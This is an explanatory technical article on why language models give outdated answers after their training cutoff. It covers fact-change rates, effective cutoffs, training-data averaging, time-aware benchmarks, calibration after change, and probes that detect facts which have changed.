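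Thomas and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 3 models to tell true from fake Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019. The models scored substantially higher on later posts. All the posts predate the models' August 2024 cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the rise. Label shift can't explain it either, because each year had equal numbers of true and fake posts. A trend in a model's scores therefore isn't enough to show that its facts have gone out of date.

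Recent data also helped in training, though less consistently. Models trained on the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on everything up to the same date, but they showed no clear advantage on arXiv papers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to name the kind of flaw behind a software vulnerability, it was 2.6 points more accurate in the following year if the labelled examples came from the latest year than if the same number came from all earlier years. The researchers recommend using older text less often in training, but still keeping some.

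### How often facts change

For facts, we can estimate directly how long an answer stays correct. Wikidata, a free database maintained by volunteers, records start and end dates for many facts, such as a coach's time at a club. We can estimate the rate of change by dividing the number of changes by the total time the records cover, including spells that haven't ended yet. From 2002 to 2026, Cristiano Ronaldo changed clubs five times, or once every 58 months. If we left out his current spell at Al Nassr, the total would drop to about 20 years, and he would seem to change clubs every 48 months.

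If a fact changes once every D months on average, and a change is equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one change within g months is

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−g/D)

Some examples show how widely the rates differ:

| Fact | Changes in the period | Average time between changes | Chance of a change within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nassr's permanent coach | 3 in 2023–2025 | 12 months | 39% | 63% |
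| Prime minister of the UK | 7 in 2000–2024 | 43 months | 13% | 24% |
| Ronaldo's club | 5 in 2002–2026 | 58 months | 10% | 19% |
| Capital of the UK | 0 in 2000–2024 | Unknown, but very long | Near 0% | Near 0% |

These are single cases, and another club or country could give quite different numbers. Ronaldo has stayed at Al Nassr while its coaches have changed, so a model can be right about the player and wrong about the coach of the same team. Even a capital's name can change, as when Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and then Astana again in 2022.

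The share of a model's answers that go out of date therefore depends on what people ask. If questions were split evenly among the four facts in the table, about 16% of the answers would have changed after six months and 27% after a year. If all the questions were about capitals, almost none of the answers would have changed. Mohsin and colleagues give a figure of "more than 50% staleness after six months" in an overview of why models give false answers. By the formula above, half of all answers change in six months only if they last less than nine months on average. An Al Nassr coach typically stays longer than that, so the figure can't be true of facts in general.

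### How old is a new model's knowledge?

The other quantity in the formula is g, the time since the model's cutoff. The table lists g for several leading models, at release and on 5 December 2026. If a developer gives only the month of the cutoff, g is counted from the last day of that month.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4.3 months | 5.2 months |
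| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3–4 months | 5.2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 months | 5.2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6.0 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 months | 7.2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 months | 10.1 months |
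| Gemini 4 Neon | None stated | 18 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the cutoffs of the current Claude models. Their release dates come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) and Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which gives only the month. The older models have their own Anthropic pages, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5*.

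Two of the dates for OpenAI's models are second-hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, but the announcement date comes from LLM Reference, a model directory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, which TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives as the release date. The cutoff of 18 May also comes from TrustList's page. Google announced its model in Kavukcuoglu's post *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, the company states no cutoff. Someone who uses Gemini 4 Neon without search can't tell from the release date how old its facts are.

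A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same cutoff, so switching to it doesn't give users more recent facts. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later, so it was further behind at release than its predecessor had been.

The gap also keeps growing as long as people use a model. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. Suppose a company built a closed-book service on it at release and never changed the model. By that date, the gap would grow from 2 months to 14, and the chance that Al Nassr's coach had changed since the cutoff would rise from 16% to 69%. The gap would average 8 months over the year.

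These figures may be too favourable, because the effective cutoff for a particular source can be earlier than the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic defines as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable".

Developers sometimes add an important missing fact by hand. Willison (2026) quotes the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before a conversation. According to the prompt, Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt adds that these events came after the training cutoff, so the notice is the model's only source of information about them. This works for a few facts that many users are likely to ask about, but nobody could list every change of coach this way.

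### Benchmarks that keep up with the date

An ordinary benchmark goes out of date along with the models. If its answer key dates from 2022, a model that says Ronaldo plays for Manchester United gets a point, and one that says Al Nassr loses it. Researchers have dealt with this by updating the answers, replacing the questions or attaching dates to them, and a low score means something different in each case:

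| Benchmark | How it handles time | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | The authors update the answers | Some of the model's answers are outdated |
| LiveCodeBench | The organisers add new programming problems | The model is weak on problems it hasn't seen |
| StreamingQA | Each question and each article has a date, and the articles end in 2020 | The model doesn't recall the news of that period |

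FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs*, comes closest to measuring concept shift. Its 600 questions include some whose answers never change, some whose answers change slowly, some whose answers change fast, and some with a false premise that the model should point out. If a closed-book model gets 70 of 100 questions right at release and 10 of those answers change over the next six months, its score falls to 60 even though the model is the same. Occasionally, a score can also rise without any change to the model because an outdated answer becomes right again, as "Manchester United" did in 2021 when Ronaldo rejoined the club.

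Programming problems are different because a correct solution usually stays correct. LiveCodeBench adds problems to test models on ones whose solutions weren't in their training text. Thomas and colleagues analysed the results of 28 models on 1,055 of its problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025. When they predicted a model's score for the next month from the average of all earlier months, the average error was 15.5 points, compared with 8.5 points when they used only the latest month. Memorised solutions can inflate scores on old problems, but they don't fully explain this difference. When the analysis included only months after each model's cutoff, using the latest score instead of the average still reduced the error by 39%.

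StreamingQA can show whether a model answers questions about some years better than others, but not how far a 2026 model has fallen behind, because the dataset's last article appeared years before any such model's cutoff. Thomas and colleagues grouped the scores by article date to compare the years. Each prompt began with the date of the question, which didn't reveal when the article had appeared.

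Two models' scores on a benchmark with updated answers are comparable only if the models are tested on the same day with the same access to search. If a model can search, or the benchmark supplies documents, its score depends on how well it finds and reads information as well as on what it has learned. Even a closed-book comparison on the same day favours the model with the later cutoff. On 5 December 2026, Claude Fable 5's cutoff is 10.1 months old and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 6.6 months old. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has an advantage on any question whose answer changed between February and mid-May, regardless of how well either model learns. Separate scores for questions whose answers last changed before both cutoffs, between them and after both would show this advantage.

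## Why does the old answer often win even when the model has read the new one?

A model with a cutoff in June 2026 has almost certainly read that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Al Nassr, because he joined more than three years earlier. It has also read many older pages that name Real Madrid as his club. Training pushes the model's probability for each answer towards that answer's frequency in the training text, and an answer that was right for nine years can easily be more frequent than its replacement.

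### The averaging effect

Take an invented example in which 1,000 sentences in the training text continue "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" with the name of a club, and nothing before the name shows when the author wrote it:

| Club | Years the sentences come from | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Madrid | 2009–2018 | 600 | 60% |
| Juventus | 2018–2021 | 150 | 15% |
| Manchester United | 2021–2022 | 100 | 10% |
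| Al Nassr | 2023–2025 | 150 | 15% |

Let sₖ be the share of club k and mₖ the probability that the model gives it. The average log loss over these sentences is

L(m) = −Σ sₖ · log mₖ

The minimum comes when mₖ = sₖ for every club. The proof takes three steps:

1. The extra loss from using m instead of s is L(m) − L(s) = −Σ sₖ · log(mₖ/sₖ).
2. Since log z is never more than z − 1, Σ sₖ · log(mₖ/sₖ) is at most Σ sₖ · (mₖ/sₖ − 1) = Σ mₖ − Σ sₖ.
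3. The shares add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for the four clubs add up to at most 1, so this difference is at most zero. The extra loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if mₖ = sₖ for every club.

The lowest possible loss in the example is 1.11. A model that gave Al Nassr a 90% probability and split the rest equally would be far more useful in December 2026, but its loss on this text would be 2.91. Further training on the same sentences would move Al Nassr's probability back towards 15%.

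The model has learned the current answer in the sense that it gives Al Nassr a probability of 15%. The answer a user sees depends on how the system picks a token. If it always takes the most likely one, it answers "Real Madrid" every time, even though Real Madrid's share in the text is only 60%. If it draws at random from the model's probabilities, it names Al Nassr in 15% of its answers. Systems can also draw at a "temperature" T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, Real Madrid gets 87% and Al Nassr 5%.

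New text corrects this only slowly. The 150 Al Nassr sentences were written over three years. At that rate, it would take another nine years for them to match the number of Real Madrid sentences, even if nobody wrote the old answer again.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested whether a model's probabilities follow the counts in its training text. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. After the words "In 2022 there", a model that treats 2022 as past should rank "was" above "is" and "will". They found the first year for which the present and future forms overtook the past form, both in the models and in counts of the same phrase in samples of the training text. In the first stage of training, that year was 2020 in the counts and 2021 and 2022 in the two models. The second stage used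 a different mix of text, for which the year in the counts was 2024, and the models moved to 2023 and 2024. The models followed the text, though this is only one narrow pattern of grammar.

Real sentences often contain hints about their date, which change the shares. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in the Al Nassr sentences as in the others, as "Saudi Pro League" might be. By Bayes' rule, each club's share after that phrase is proportional to its old share times the frequency of the phrase in its sentences. Al Nassr gets 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.85 for the other three clubs together, so its probability rises to 64%. It overtakes Real Madrid once the phrase is more than four times as common in its sentences. A bare question has no such hint, and the present tense of "plays" doesn't help, because match reports from 2014 used it too. Mohsin and colleagues warn that a model trained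 on several undated versions of a fact may give different answers after small changes to the prompt, as we would expect from this calculation.

### The effective cutoff

The reported cutoff gives the date of the newest training text, but the averaging effect depends on how much text there is from each period. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff to capture the difference. They measured it for Wikipedia in four steps:

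1. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected the version of each page that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.
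3. They averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The method works because editors keep changing the pages. A model that learned mainly from the 2019 version of a page gives higher probabilities to that version's wording than to later wording.

Three model families trained on the Pile, an open collection of text from 22 sources, best matched the version of Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the Pile's own copy. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA models, best matched versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. A page about Ronaldo from mid-2019 would list his club as Juventus, while one from March 2023 would list Al Nassr.

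The cause was in the training data. Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens from several models' training sets for near copies of the Wikipedia pages, and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

**New crawls contain old pages.** Other websites keep years-old copies of Wikipedia pages, so a Common Crawl download from 2023 contains versions going back to 2016. The training data for the model FalconRW excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of around January 2020 because it had learned from copies on other sites.

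Developers try to remove repeated documents from the training data, a step called deduplication, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Each missed copy increases that version's share of the data. The official 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contained each page only once, so leftover copies of an older version can outnumber it.

The best evidence that the number of copies matters comes from Pythia, one of the model families trained on the Pile. The Pile's makers deliberately included Wikipedia three times. Pythia's developers also trained versions on a deduplicated Pile. These versions had no sharp minimum in March 2020, and their effective cutoff was earlier. Successful deduplication can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes extra copies of the newest version.

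On *New York Times* articles, by contrast, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ended, so the effective cutoff matched the reported one. Publishers rarely rewrite news articles, so there are fewer competing versions. Even so, the averaging effect can still occur. A model may have learned the articles from 2014 and 2020 equally well, but if more of them name Real Madrid than Juventus, Real Madrid remains the more likely answer.

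### How reliable are reported cutoffs?

Researchers have since tested newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the scores. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026 and looked for the first month in which accuracy had fallen to its later, low level.

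| Model | Reported cutoff | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | Wikipedia versions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | Wikipedia versions |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | News questions |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Financial questions |
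| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Financial questions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Financial questions |

The measured dates are not directly comparable, because a model can match the wording of old Wikipedia pages and still have learned recent news. Across the five OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models, the Wikipedia test gave dates 37 to 63 months before the reported cutoff. The test based on "was" and "is" was off by only about 10 months on average across 13 models. So the models had learned signs of the later date, even though their Wikipedia text was old.

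Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and an invented one for the rest. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, they declined to answer 54% of the prompts.

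Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped in two steps. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may reflect separate phases of training. Another possible reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so less text about recent events exists when training begins. The model also declined more often to answer questions about each later period, so part of the drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

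Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before the date at which its scores dropped. Grok 4 gave November 2023, although both its developer's stated cutoff and the test pointed to late 2024.

A reported cutoff can also be too early. GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff is 30 April 2026, but its accuracy on facts from May was still above the low level it reached on later facts. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, they again got June as the month when the model reached that level. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the resampled dates ranged from March to June, so it is less clear how far its knowledge extends past mid-February. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in the month of its reported cutoff, but its accuracy had started to fall eight months earlier, in October 2025, so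 a single date can't describe the decline.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how a model can pick up information from after its stated cutoff. That date may refer only to the main training text, while the examples of users' preferences used to shape the model afterwards come from later months. A system prompt can also mention newer events. The paper's GPT-4o example shows how hard this is to prove. The model had a reported cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. But newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting by October, so the model might have guessed.

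### Is the newer fact missing or outvoted?

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that favour an outdated answer have also learned its replacement. They used Wikidata to collect 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They included a change only if the old holder had served at least 180 days and the new one started within 60 days of the old one's departure.

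They tested four base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as chatbots. Each model received two questions of the following form:

- Plain: "Who is the head coach of this club?"
- Dated: "As of 2021, who was the head coach of this club?", with a year from the new holder's term.

For each question, the researchers computed the average log probability per token of the old and the new name. A record counted as a conflict if the old name scored higher after the plain question and the new name scored higher after the dated question. For example, a record would be a conflict if the old name scored −1.5 and the new name −2.0 after the plain question, but the old name scored −2.4 and the new name −1.2 after the dated question.

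A reversal could still happen when the model has learned little about the new holder. The researchers therefore kept a record only if the new name scored at least −3 after the dated question, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. The new name in the example passes easily.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among them | Conflicts reversed by a second date cue |
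|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% |

The second date cue was a shorter phrase, such as "In 2021:", placed before the plain question. The first cue had reversed every conflict by definition, so the last column shows how well the effect carries over to other wording. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact reversed only 15% to 42% of conflicts, so naming a year seems to help more than asking for current information.

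These results show that a model that gives an outdated answer sometimes also has the newer one, but they suggest that these models usually do not. After the plain question, Llama ranked the old name higher for 54% of all records, but only 7.3% of all records were conflicts before the filter. The date therefore reversed about one in seven of Llama's outdated preferences, and about one in 22 for the smallest model.

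Some reversals may also be due to chance. The published rates imply that the dated question moved 2.8% of Llama's records in the wrong direction, from the new name to the old. For the smallest model, 2.4% moved in the right direction and 1.9% in the wrong one, so the date made little difference overall. The filter removes some doubtful cases but can't identify which remaining reversals happened by chance.

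The conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021 in the three larger models. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many from 2022 to 2024. This fits the averaging effect, since there has been less time for people to write about a recent change. But Hossain and colleagues did not count how often each name appeared in the training data, so they couldn't test that explanation directly. They write that politics had the highest conflict rate in every model, but in their figures, head coaches had the highest rate for Mistral and Llama, at 6.6% and 7.6% of all coaching records.

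The "new" answer is sometimes outdated too. One record covers François Hollande replacing Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France in 2012, and neither man is president in 2026. The test compares two successive holders of a position, so it doesn't establish whether the model can name the current one.

### Moving the date's effect from one run to another

Hossain and colleagues then used activation patching to see where in the network the date changes the answer. A language model processes text in layers, 28 or 32 of them in these models. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, which we can call the token's state. The experiment had four steps:

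1. Run the model on the dated question and save the state of the last token at one layer.
2. Run the model on the plain question. At the same layer, replace the last token's state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish their work, and compare the scores of the two names.
4. Repeat this for every layer and every conflict.

At the best layer, the replacement made the new name win in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. That layer was near the end of each network, and in Llama it was the last one. The replacement had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers.

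The high success rate there is not very surprising, because the model computes its next token from the last token's final state. Replacing that state therefore almost copies the dated run's prediction for the start of the name. Replacing the last token's state in earlier layers had little effect, which is more informative because it suggests that information from the date reaches that position late.

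In a second experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between the dated and plain states over many conflicts and added this average to the plain run's state. This change reversed 29% to 62% of the conflicts. A random change of the same size reversed 18% to 31%, which suggests that many conflicts were close to a tie. For Mistral, the averaged change beat the random one by only 5 percentage points. The averaged change also worked in early layers, where patching had failed, so the experiments do not identify one place where the model stores its preference for the old answer.

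Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that help three small chat models use a date to choose an answer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these ones link a year in the prompt to the person or country after it. Switching off two of them lowered Llama 2's average score on questions about a given year from 29.7% to 25.6%, but hardly changed its score on timeless facts. The drop is modest, so other components must carry information about the date too.

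None of this gives a practical way to find outdated answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to recognise conflicts from the model's internal state after the plain question. It scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the main setting they report, it caught between 3% and 23% of the conflicts. The conflicts also differed between models. Of the 1,287 records that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four.

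The results may not carry over to chatbots. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and when the models wrote freely, they often described the office instead of naming anyone. With the short date cue, they produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of the conflicts tested, far below the 61% to 81% in the comparison of two names. Larger models in everyday use can also default to the old answer, as *ViAdminShift* (2026) found with questions about Vietnam's redrawn administrative map.

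### Three causes of an outdated answer

Suppose a closed-book model says that Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid. The same words can have different causes:

| Cause | Training text that names Al Nassr | Likely effect of a date cue |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | None | Can't supply the club |
| Read too rarely | Too little for the model to recall it | Weak or unreliable |
| Read but outvoted | Enough to recall it, but less than for an older club | Often brings out Al Nassr |

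The model with a cutoff in June 2022 belongs in the first row.

A model can fail to give the new answer because it read that answer too few times, or because it read the old one more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that models recall a fact better the more often it appears in training. Suppose only five sentences in the whole training text mention a reserve player's club, and three of them name his new one. With so few sentences, the model may not have learned either answer. In the invented example, 150 sentences name Al Nassr, which may be plenty to learn from, but four times as many name Real Madrid.

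Claude Haiku 4.5 may be an example of a model that read new facts too rarely to learn them. Anthropic says that the model's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and that its training data run to July. Its accuracy on the financial questions fell from 37.0% for January to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and stayed low. It had presumably read something about the following months, but too little to affect its score much. The exact month of the drop is uncertain, and most of the dates estimated by resampling fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

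The boundary between the last two causes is a matter of degree. If Hossain and colleagues had set their filter at −4 instead of −3, it would have kept 52% of the records for the smallest model instead of 28%. Many facts would then have counted as "known" instead of "missing", even though the model's knowledge would have been the same.

The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. A model that has never read the new answer needs newer text or an outside document. One that has read it too rarely may need more examples of it. If old answers outnumber new ones in the training data, adding copies of the new text can raise its share, as the Pile's extra copies of Wikipedia did for Wikipedia, and training on text with dates could teach the model which answer belongs to which period.

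## Why does the model sound sure of an outdated answer?

A closed-book model computes both its answer and its confidence from its weights and the prompt. When a footballer changes clubs after the training cutoff, the weights stay the same. Given the same prompt, the model gives the same answer with the same probability as before, even though that answer is now less likely to be right.

### When facts change and confidence doesn't

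Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about current facts, each with 95% confidence. At its cutoff, 950 of the answers are right, so it is well calibrated on these questions. Then 30% of the facts change, equally often among the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong:

| | At the cutoff | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 665 |
| Outdated answers | 0 | 285 |
| Answers that were never right | 50 | 50 |
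| Accuracy | 95% | 66.5% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 28.5 points |

If the model has confidence c and a share h of the facts changes, its accuracy falls from c to c · (1 − h), and it becomes overconfident by c · h. The gap is therefore widest for the answers in which the model's confidence was highest and, before the changes, justified. At a confidence of 50%, a change in 30% of the facts would produce a gap of only 15 points.

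This rule roughly matches real data. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested Google's language model T5 on 322 questions after training it on answers from 2018. By 2021, 157 of the answers had changed. The rule predicts that accuracy would fall from 36.0% to 18.4%, and it fell to 17.4%. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

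Multiplying every confidence by 0.7 would restore the average in the invented example, since 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%. But the model would be only 66.5% sure that Paris is the capital of France, and just as sure of the name of a football coach. A useful correction has to lower confidence most for the facts most likely to have changed.

Training can't make that correction on its own, because log loss fits the model's probabilities to the training text, which events after the cutoff can't change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites this fit to explain why models are often well calibrated before any further training.

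### Probability, stated confidence and tone

A model can seem sure in three ways that need not agree:

| | Example | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 60% for "Real Madrid" | Frequencies in the training text, and later fine-tuning |
| Stated confidence | "I am 90% sure" | Examples of people and models stating how sure they are |
| Tone | "He plays for Real Madrid." | How people usually write about such facts |

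Users normally see the model's answer but not the probability behind it. A model that gives Real Madrid a probability of only 60%, as in the invented example with 1,000 sentences, can write the same flat statement as one that gives it 99%. The training text encourages this tone, because a journalist reporting on a match in 2014 had no reason to add "as far as I know". So a model can sound sure even when its training text names several clubs. If a fact first changed after the training cutoff, the old answer's probability may also be high, because no training text names the new answer.

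Later training can also weaken the link between probability and accuracy. Kalai and his co-authors reprint OpenAI's plots, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn rewards, so the argument about log loss no longer applies.

A model's stated confidence is not a direct reading of its token probabilities either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may be learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise number too much. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hallucinated answers had the highest confidence of any kind of error, averaging 0.84 before the models reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards. Confidence was lower when a model lacked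 the knowledge, and lowest when its reasoning failed. This fits the idea that a model can produce a wrong answer as readily as a right one, but the result covers hallucinations in general, and the first study leaves out claims whose truth changes over time.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so it always scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

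They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a chance c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

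Now apply the rule to the model that is 95% sure, with a threshold of 90%:

| | By the model's own estimate | After 30% of the facts change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 95% | 66.5% |
| Average score for answering | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 | 0.665 − 0.335 × 9 = −2.35 |
| Score for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The model follows the rule exactly and still loses 2.35 points per question. The penalty encourages a model to express the doubt it has, but this model has almost none. The grading argument does apply when the model is already unsure. If the model gave Real Madrid a probability of 60%, right-or-wrong grading would favour naming the club, while a 75% threshold would favour "I don't know".

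The rest of the paper's theory doesn't cover expired facts either. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, it predicts that a base model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. But a famous player's former club may appear there thousands of times. The theory also excludes errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. The date of an undated question is also missing context. The paper's short passage on distribution shift is about unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Mohsin and colleagues list outdated training data and benchmark grading as separate causes of hallucination, which seems right.

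Grading makes the problem worse when the answer key is old, because a model earns a point for the outdated answer and none for expressing doubt. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, found expired answers in several popular test sets. One question asks which Italian club Edoardo Soleri is on loan from. The key from 2018 gives A.S. Roma, but the answer in 2025 was Spezia. Another question asks for the host of the next Winter Olympics, and the key gives Beijing. The paper updates the answer to Milan, which also expired when the Games ended in February 2026.

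Penalties for wrong answers could help if the answer key were newer than the training text. The model would then lose points for outdated answers about coaches but not for its answers about capitals, and could learn to be more careful about coaches.

### Can confidence checks find outdated facts?

Many systems that look facts up only when needed do so when the model's confidence is low. The tests by Elbadry and colleagues, mentioned earlier, showed that low confidence is a poor trigger for facts that changed after the cutoff. They used Wikidata to build 3,511 questions with a year in them, such as "Who coaches PSG in 2026?", covering 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. They put the questions to six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and took the current answers from Wikidata's April 2026 records.

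They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would get 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin between the most likely tokens | 0.49 |
| Spread of the token probabilities (entropy) | 0.53 |
| Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 0.54 |
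| Probes trained to detect truth or uncertainty | 0.53–0.56 |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 0.87 |

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. The last probe in the table learned its weights from facts labelled as changed or unchanged, and read the state at the start of the model's answer. Its AUROC on facts absent from its training data ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models.

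The confidence checks failed because many outdated answers look just like right ones. Elbadry and her colleagues examined answers naming someone who had left the post before the cutoff. A check that flagged the top fifth of entropy values missed 55% of these answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than a typical right answer. Asking again doesn't expose the error if the model keeps giving the same outdated name.

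By the paper's counts, however, only about 28% of the wrong answers about changed facts named a former holder. The rest matched nobody in the records, either because the model invented a name or because the records or the name matching were incomplete. So the AUROC figures measure how well a method finds questions whose answers have changed, whatever answer the model gives.

The researchers also simulated a system that can afford to look up 20% of the questions:

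| How the system chooses what to check | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

The two probes had the same access to the model, so the better result must come from what the second one learned to detect. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. Accuracy reached 76.5% with the changed-fact probe, 73.0% with entropy and 71.7% with random checks.

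The 45% for entropy is surprisingly high for a method whose AUROC is close to chance, and the two tests may have used different sets of questions. A second simulation included only answers that named a real past or present holder. In that simulation, the probe caught 66% of the outdated errors, while the best of nine confidence-based methods caught 34%. Another of the nine, which used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, caught 32%.

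### How can old weights signal a new change?

Although the weights have no record of events after the training text ended, they can contain evidence that a change was likely, such as how often a post is refilled, how long its holder has served or when a term ends.

The simplest such evidence is how often a fact changed before the cutoff, which we can put into the constant-rate formula from the section on how quickly models fall behind. A team that had six new coaches in the 12 years before the cutoff changed coach every two years on average, so the chance of another change within two years is 1 − e^(−2/2), or 63%. This calculation uses no information from the model, yet its AUROC of 0.71 beat every confidence-based method. It works only for facts with at least one recorded change, which make up 92% of the questions. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. On the other 8%, where the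 formula can't rank the facts, the probe still reached 0.78, so it must use more than the recorded rate of change.

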